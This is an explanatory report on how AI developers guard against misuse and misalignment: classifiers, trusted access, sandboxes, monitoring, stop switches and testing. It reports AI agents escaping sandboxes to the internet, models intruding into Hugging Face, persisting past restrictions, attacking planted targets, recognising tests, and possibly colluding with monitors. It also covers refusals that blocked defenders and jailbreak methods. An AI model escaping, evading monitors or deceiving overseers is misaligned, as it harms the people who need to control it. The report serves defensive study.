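Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a plain-language "constitution" listing content to allow, such as explanations of school chemistry, and content to block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, disguised some as known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the protected model writes it, estimates after each word or word fragment how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if that estimate passes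 a set limit.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most dangerous questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but it relied on a fault in the surrounding software that let a little more text through after the classifier was triggered.

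The prototype also refused a great many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. In those tests, adding the classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts the model refused from 14% to more than 95%. The classifiers also increased refusals on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were spent on the stricter prototype, not on this version.

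Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they worry most about a novice who needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An expert who lacks one detail may need only one answer, and the red-teamers did extract some harmful information.

These 2025 figures are out of date. Red-teamers later got past this design by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in disguised language. Such attacks often make the model less capable. In one test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) expected attackers to find methods that reduce capability less, and they built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it.

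That classifier alone took 50% more computing power than the previous generation's pair. To reduce the computation, they first screened conversations with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses values the model has already computed. It can be oversensitive, since a flag only sends the conversation to the larger classifier. About 5.5% of traffic reached that classifier, and the system then combined its score with the probe's.

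Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the finished system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, a method that worked on more than five of eight target questions, but no method that worked on all eight. In the previous generation, red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so the new system looks stronger, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how much stronger. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

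The saving in computing power is clearer. The new system needs 3.5% of what the previous generation's classifiers used. In a month-long background trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but they also measured the generation just before theirs at 0.073%, so most of the drop in refusals came before the new design.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

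Refusal rates stay low only if classifiers block a narrow range of requests. Anthropic widened that range when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a much larger "safety margin" than any earlier model had. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this margin as requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous.

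In biology, the classifier's safety margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was because dangerous and beneficial work can look identical. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. When the classifier flagged a biology question, the system passed it to a less capable model instead of refusing.

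In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut these handovers by about 85%. This helped patients asking about lab results, but mostly not virologists, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per coding session, partly because the company now let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still didn't let ordinary users use the model to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

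### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. In a hypothetical set of 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful conversations flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95.
- Harmless conversations flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000.
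- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Fewer than one in a hundred flags is correct, and five attackers go undetected. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would still leave about 5,000 innocent people flagged. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000.

This limits how a developer can respond to a flag. Sending 10,000 people out of 10 million to a weaker model is a tolerable nuisance, but banning them or reporting them to the police would not be tolerable.

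One remedy is to look at the whole account instead of a single conversation. As Clifford describes it, a user who keeps triggering the filters may get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. This works less well when false alarms keep falling on the same honest user. A virologist may set off the classifier every working day, and her record can end up looking worse than that of a careful terrorist. If false alarms were random, the method would work very well, because at a rate of 0.1% an honest user would have about a one-in-a-million chance of three or more in 20 conversations.

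Account monitoring also depends on the attacker needing several tries and being unable to start again easily under another name. Anthropic reports that companies copying its models' abilities have used thousands of fake accounts, so a ban may do little to stop a well-organised attacker. Privacy limits monitoring too, because a developer can't review conversations it doesn't keep. For business customers, Anthropic is introducing a system in which the customer stores the data and, by default, does any human review itself. This protects trade secrets but relies on the customer to investigate its own staff.

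### Checking who is asking

A virologist and a terrorist can send a model the same question, word for word. Even better analysis of the question can't tell them apart, so developers have turned to checking who is asking. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and releasing each category only to users with matching credentials, such as confirmed employment at a research institution. Everyday questions would need no check, and the model would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. He acknowledges drawbacks for privacy and fairness. For example, a capable researcher with no institutional affiliation might fail the check.

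Companies now run such programmes, usually under the name "trusted access". At first they differed on how many people to admit. In April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. Wider access helps more defenders but also gives impostors more chances to get in.

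OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has a lower tier, Blue, and an upper tier, Red. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often models completed requests for advanced work such as building chains of exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. A specialised model in Red completed 95.0%.

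Blue had removed the outer layer of screening, but the model still refused nearly every request in this test because of its own refusal training. Reaching 95% required a separate model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. The test covered only the riskiest kinds of request, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with routine defensive work.

For individuals seeking access, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and know-your-customer screening; a business address alone is not enough. OpenAI has also required individual members to sign in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved researcher's account. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed the affected individuals from the Blue tier and asked them to apply again.

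For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to request wider use of its mainline models by describing themselves and their planned work. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-sciences model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen and Moderna among the model's first customers and reported that applicants need strong security controls and a legitimate research purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription doesn't by itself give access to the model.

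Anthropic instead offers the same model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards on Mythos for vetted users. The table lists the programmes as described in OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's announcement of the 5.1 models.

| Programme | Who can get in | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations doing authorised security work | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; the stronger Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
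| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Users with a further approval | Fewer refusals from Astra; specialised cyber models, with a separate approval for the newest |
| OpenAI, biology research | Vetted organisations | Mainline models for legitimate biology |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations, for approved users only | A specialised life-sciences model |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Defensive security workers | Some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards; Mythos models to follow |
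| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | First participants enrolled with the US government | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research |

All these programmes rely on credentials being hard to fake and their holders meaning well. A terrorist with a job at a respected laboratory would pass. The programmes also make honest security workers the people most likely to run a powerful hacking model with few restraints. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment", and it advised approved customers to run them in closed-off environments and review the models' actions.

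### Identity checks and the law

OpenAI and Anthropic present their checks as conditions of their own programmes rather than as legal duties. An attacker could also rent cloud computing to run their own model. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal is not binding unless the department makes it a final rule.

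Export controls can create a sudden need for identity checks. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

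But nationality is a poor predictor of misuse. The order shut out honest researchers abroad, while an American criminal could have passed a nationality check. A company may also know its customers well enough to judge their work without knowing their citizenship.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could do the same. It retrained its classifier to block the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that programmers would see more false alarms during routine work.

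Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on going beyond existing tools, because weaker models could already do what it unlocked.

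### When the safeguards stop the defender

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done. They first sent the material to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

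Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running it locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

This is the base-rate problem from the defender's side. A log full of attack commands looks as malicious to a classifier as any other request, and only the sender's identity shows that it is innocent. Trusted access can help, and OpenAI now recommends the Blue tier for incident response. But a company needs to get approval before an attack, because it may not have time to apply during one. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

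Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model had attacked it, but noted that the attacker wasn't bound by any usage policy. The attack came from OpenAI's own models, so safeguards against misuse slowed down Hugging Face without restraining those models.

### Stolen weights and open weights

All the layers so far work only while the developer runs the model. Thieves who copy the weights can run the model on their own computers, where no classifier screens their requests and they have no account to ban. *Addressing Misuse*, a short online summary of a layered approach like Google DeepMind's, gives this as the reason for securing the weights. Stealing weights takes a much more capable adversary than misusing a chatbot does, because the thief has to break into a technology company or find help inside it. The strictest security standards are therefore written with government spies in mind.

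A developer who publishes the weights gives up the same layers voluntarily. Clifford points out that users can switch off filters on a downloaded model by changing a few lines of code. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but a determined user can remove it. He cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200. After release, the developer has no reliable way to see who is using the model or how they have changed it.

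The only remaining safeguard is whatever the developer did before release to limit the model's knowledge. If the developer filtered the training data, the model might be unable to give the man with the virus the answer, at least until he adds the missing material himself. The Frontier Model Forum warns that making a trained model "unlearn" something may be even weaker than filtering, because a little further training can bring the knowledge back.

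In July, Hugging Face needed the same independence from providers that let a terrorist escape supervision. GLM-5.2 was useful because the company could use it without going through a provider, but an attacker could have downloaded it on the same terms. Once the weights are public, a developer can't offer that freedom to companies like Hugging Face and withhold it from attackers.

Open models also limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. If someone can get equally good help from a model on their own computer, refusing them elsewhere makes little difference. Google accounts for this in its framework by considering the abilities of other public models when it judges misuse risk. Clifford concludes that if a single misuse could be catastrophic, developers may have to hold a model back until the safeguards are more reliable. For open weights, they have to make that decision before release,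 because they can retrain a classifier after an attack but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

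## Safeguards against misalignment: training, monitoring and limited permissions

To stop the office worker's agent from breaking into a supplier's network to find the price of gloves, the developer would have had to shape what the agent tried to do, limit what it could reach, or notice what it was doing in time to stop it. An identity check would not have prevented the break-in.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), traces misuse and loss of control to different choices by developers. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards around it and how the developer tests them, while the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

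A misaligned model can also do damage before release. While preparing to launch Astra, OpenAI noted that the risk of the model itself taking unauthorised actions applied to internal development as well as external deployment.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI tightened its rules for training, testing and releasing models after its own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it published an account of the changes on 18 November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report by 日本時事新聞, lists four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage a model has reached.

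| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed-off environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | A much wider range of users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event |

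A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it is strict during research because the model hasn't yet completed the safety training and checks needed for release, and because it carries out huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Research projects can also be larger than anything a customer would run. For example, OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

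OpenAI therefore isolates its models most tightly at the stage when the fewest people can use them.

### Alignment training

Alignment training is meant to remove the cause of the harm by giving the model aims that would keep it out of the supplier's network even if it could get in. *Addressing Misalignment*, an online summary of an approach like Google DeepMind's, describes two ways training goes wrong. In one, the developer rewards the wrong thing, such as every correct price regardless of how the agent found it. In the other, the model learns a goal that fits the training examples but leads to unintended behavior in a new situation. For example, if an agent never encountered a login page in training, the goals "respect access limits" and "get the page" would have earned it the same rewards.

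Better supervision addresses the first problem. People can't always judge a complicated answer, so researchers have AI systems criticise each other's work, or have two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Researchers address the second problem by widening the range of training examples and looking for situations in which the model behaves badly.

OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It trains them to be honest about what they have done and tries to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight. An agent can also break a restriction because it has forgotten it, without any hidden goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became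 worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

Training seems to make a large difference, at least in tests. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But a model that behaved well in all of 300 independent tests could plausibly still fail 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million sessions.

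Developers also have to assume that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. A model that knows its goal differs from its developer's might behave well as long as it thinks someone is testing it. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic says its assessment is limited partly because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

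### Limits on permissions and network access

Permission limits work whatever the model's goals are, and they don't require anyone to detect a bad intention first. If the office worker's agent can only read public web pages, it can't break into the supplier's network.

For research, OpenAI uses three barriers. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the cluster of machines cuts it off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing whether they can get through. OpenAI designed the network controls so that one compromised program or service alone would not give a model unauthorised access to the internet or another internal network. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also encrypts checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Encryption should make a stolen copy useless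 to a thief, and presumably also to a model that tried to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems.

All this has slowed OpenAI's research. In August the company was still holding back a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs until it could move them into the stricter environments.

The barriers work only if the model can't find a hole in them, and a model that is good at hacking is more likely to find one. OpenAI concluded from the July intrusion that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. In a smaller failure on 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet through a fault in the environment's network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.

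Limiting a model's permissions also makes it less useful. A company that wants a model to write its software has to give the model access to its source code. OpenAI calls the move from research to internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company runs on. After that move, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's alignment.

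### Monitoring what the model does

A monitor for misalignment has to examine what the model does between the request and the answer, including which files it opens, which programs it runs and where it sends data. OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

Checking each action separately isn't enough. In July, OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire session.

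OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed case was a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments for no good reason. It did no damage, but such behaviour would matter a great deal if it succeeded.

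Like Anthropic's newer classifiers against misuse, OpenAI's monitoring starts with a check that uses little compute and reserves more compute-intensive checks for suspicious cases. According to the headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), small probes first read the model's internal activity. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and then people respond.

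Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal between tasks. If OpenAI monitored half of its total computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the share it monitors, and that customers would not pay for the monitoring of internal research.

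OpenAI's monitoring has expanded quickly. Before August, it focused on internal deployments and the training of leading models, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The August rule for models at Sol's level or above also covers evaluations with tools, and for Astra it covers all use with tools. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in all internal use with tools.

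A monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough for someone to act on it. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, or they were supposed to pause the work. A fast agent could do a lot in the hour or so that these targets allow.

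In the September incident, the monitor detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If this counted as a breach of a critical boundary, staff took several times longer than their own limit allowed. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when a monitor finds that a research model has reached the internet.

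False alarms are a problem here too. OpenAI warned Astra's users that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Most of these monitors are AI models, because there is too much activity for staff to read. Developers therefore also assume that the monitoring model won't collude with the model it watches. *Addressing Misalignment* lists resistance to such collusion as a requirement for effective monitoring.

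### Anthropic's logs of staff and models

In February 2026, Anthropic's internal monitoring included automated, after-the-fact reviews of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By August, it also had offline monitoring during training and evaluations. Anthropic separately listed measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes, code review and classifiers in internal deployments.

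Reviewing sessions afterwards can expose slow sabotage. If a model weakens safety research a little at a time, an investigator who finds the pattern a week later may still be able to repair the damage. Review afterwards would be useless against an action that does irreversible harm within minutes.

Anthropic plans to keep central logs of critical AI development work by both staff and models, so it doesn't need to know in advance whether the danger is misuse or misalignment. The logs should record changes such as switching off a safety test or altering training data, regardless of whether an employee made the change, a model made it, or an employee told a model to make it. Investigators can work out the intention later, but they need a log that neither employees nor models can edit, and a definition of "critical" broad enough to include the work where sabotage would happen.

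In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judges that its safeguards would "likely" prevent catastrophe from internal use of a misaligned model if the misalignment was already known or appeared only in certain situations. It considers prevention only "somewhat likely" if the model was misaligned in all situations without anyone knowing.

Outsiders have had little chance to check such judgements, though both companies are starting to give some of them access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a measure of how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the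 first outside groups to assess from inside the company its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### Why reading a model's reasoning may stop being enough

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads it can catch a harmful plan earlier than one that reads only a record of actions. For example, if an agent looking for a supplier's price list writes that the list is behind a login and that it will look for a way in, the monitor can stop it before it tries to get into the supplier's network.

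Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the parts that matter, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI therefore tests each model during training and before release to see how easy it is to monitor.

Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning will probably get harder. The reasoning may not match what drives the model's behaviour, and researchers can't yet reliably check whether it does. More capable models may also be able to do more of the work without writing it out. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had only a limited ability to reason in ways people couldn't read. That argument would be weaker for a model that could do more unwritten reasoning.

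Developers can also make the evidence unreliable by training against a monitor's findings, as Shah and colleagues warned. In October, OpenAI devoted a separate part of its account to how to monitor agents without creating an incentive for concealment or evasion. *Addressing Misalignment* lists visible reasoning among the design choices that can reduce performance, so commercial pressure might tempt a company to give it up for a faster or more capable model.

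Google DeepMind acknowledges that reading what a model writes may no longer be enough once the model can reason effectively in ways people can't follow. Developers would then have to depend more on the model's internal activity and its actions. Probes of internal activity may still pick up something the model didn't write, but they detect only the patterns that researchers have trained them to recognise. The model's actions may reveal the problem only once the damage has begun. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged limits to reading what models write. OpenAI describes its monitoring as a second layer that can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

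### Human approval for serious actions

A developer can require the model to ask the user for permission before it does anything serious. This helps when the user would refuse. If the agent had asked the office worker for permission to get around a supplier's login, the worker would presumably have said no and phoned the supplier.

At OpenAI, a check called Auto-Review runs by default when employees use Codex, the company's coding assistant. It assesses actions that look risky and sends them back to the user. Outside the company, Astra's monitor may ask ChatGPT or Codex users to review an action before a task continues. When a customer's software calls the model through OpenAI's API, there may be nobody to ask, and the task stops.

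The model also has to comply when Auto-Review rejects an action. OpenAI tested this with office tasks that began just after a rejection. A model could stop, find a safer alternative, try a similar command again or exploit a weakness to get around the check. In these tests, Astra never tried to circumvent Auto-Review.

Asking for approval works only if the user is honest and understands the question. A criminal would agree to the break-in, and a busy employee may agree to anything by the fiftieth request of the day. Approval is also impractical for OpenAI's largest research projects. If each of 10,000 agents asked for permission once an hour and each decision took a minute, about 167 people would have to answer requests full-time.

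### Stopping a model

Even a prompt and correct alarm is of little use if nobody can stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to stop models. The system tracks research jobs such as training, evaluations and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. A job has to request computing time whenever the model is to produce more output, and at the next request the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

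Two features make the switch harder to disable. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs that depend on it can't continue. In November it covered all research jobs with frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. The company handles its public services separately.

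The 35 seconds start only after a person decides to intervene or an automatic rule triggers an intervention. In the September incident, detection and review took up nearly all of the time, so a faster switch would have changed little. Stopping the output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. It wouldn't recall a message or, presumably, end a program that the model had started on somebody else's computer. Control Room also couldn't stop a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere, because that copy wouldn't request its permission.

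A developer may also need to stop a whole training programme and accept the delay. After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. After the September incident, it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases for training a goal to work towards and offered only initial guidelines. For now, OpenAI's internal safety advisory group may review the decisions made at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

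## How tests for misuse differ from tests for misalignment

A test for misuse has to find the most help that a hostile person, such as the man with the virus, could get from a model. When testing for misalignment, the developer has to see what the model does when nobody asks for harm, including whether the office worker's agent would break into a supplier's network. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction between what a model can do and whether it will behave as intended.

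In a misuse test, testers play the attacker and push the model as hard as they can, but in a misalignment test they have to hold back. If an agent breaks into a system because a tester told it to, the result is little evidence of what it would have done for an honest user.

### Testing a model without its refusals

If a model refuses a question, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which has had much less training to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model was told to run a weeks-long campaign on simulated social media, either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. At the hardest level, the helpful-only version had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The finished version refused to take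 part. Tests of the finished version alone would not have shown what someone could do with it after a successful jailbreak.

Anthropic still called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the top of the scale, so the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. Also, another model simulated the people the campaign was meant to influence, and real voters might be harder to persuade.

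Besides removing the model's refusals, testers need strong elicitation, which means giving the model good instructions, suitable tools and repeated attempts, as a determined attacker would. A low score after a few careless prompts may reflect poor testing more than the model's limits.

### Uplift trials with human participants

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people, which the model's own test score doesn't show. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the usual tools, then compare the results.

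*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks modelling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

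Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. More people in the AI group got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though that estimate was also compatible with no benefit.

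Computer-based tests had suggested much greater uplift. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered 57 novices, 10 on written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 on longer programming tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with a model's help, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

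*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that a chatbot's inability to teach people to work with their hands explains only part of the gap. The paper re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

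That raises the success rate at the practical step from 21% to as much as 41%. Nobody can know how the others would have done with better advice, but the models' mistakes clearly held some people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The trial is therefore weak evidence that current models are safe. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

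A developer can also compare its model with one that attackers could already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either its new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. They did no laboratory work, and the sample was too small for a statistically significant result. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small trial that mainly compared two models with each other.

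### Red-teaming the safeguards

Once testers know what the model can do, they put the safeguards back and try to get past them. Anthropic's bounty programmes test its classifiers this way. A simpler test is to send a fixed set of harmful requests and count the refusals.

Anthropic's cyber test of Mythos 5.1 in Claude Code used 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Testers ran each request ten times. The model refused in 90.3% of the 610 malicious runs, so it was willing to help in about 59 of them. It helped in 98.4% of the permitted runs. Anthropic left out the extra safeguards it adds in real use, so the test measured only the model's own refusals.

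The older Claude Opus 5 refused only 83.6% of the malicious runs. But in a separate test of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Mythos 5.1 only 85.71%. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the requests in the test. Neither test includes a criminal who keeps rephrasing a refused request, so developers also need to test with people or programs that adapt their attacks.

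### Looking for harm that nobody requested

Misalignment can appear in almost any task, so testers start with a broad search. In Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions. It played the users, supplied tools, and could rewind a conversation to try something else. A judge model scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic used an earlier model, Mythos 5, as both an investigator and the judge, so the audit may miss problems that Mythos 5 is bad at recognising.

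The audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Its main score combines helping users do harm with taking harmful actions on the model's own initiative, which the rest of the industry's rules treat separately. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more than Opus 5, but was less likely to ignore explicit limits on its actions. Readers can't tell from the combined score alone which of these changed.

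The audit scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the scenarios that Anthropic chose. The system card also reports how often particular kinds of misconduct occurred:

| What Anthropic measured | Rate for Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Internal use: responses in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks | Below 0.01% |
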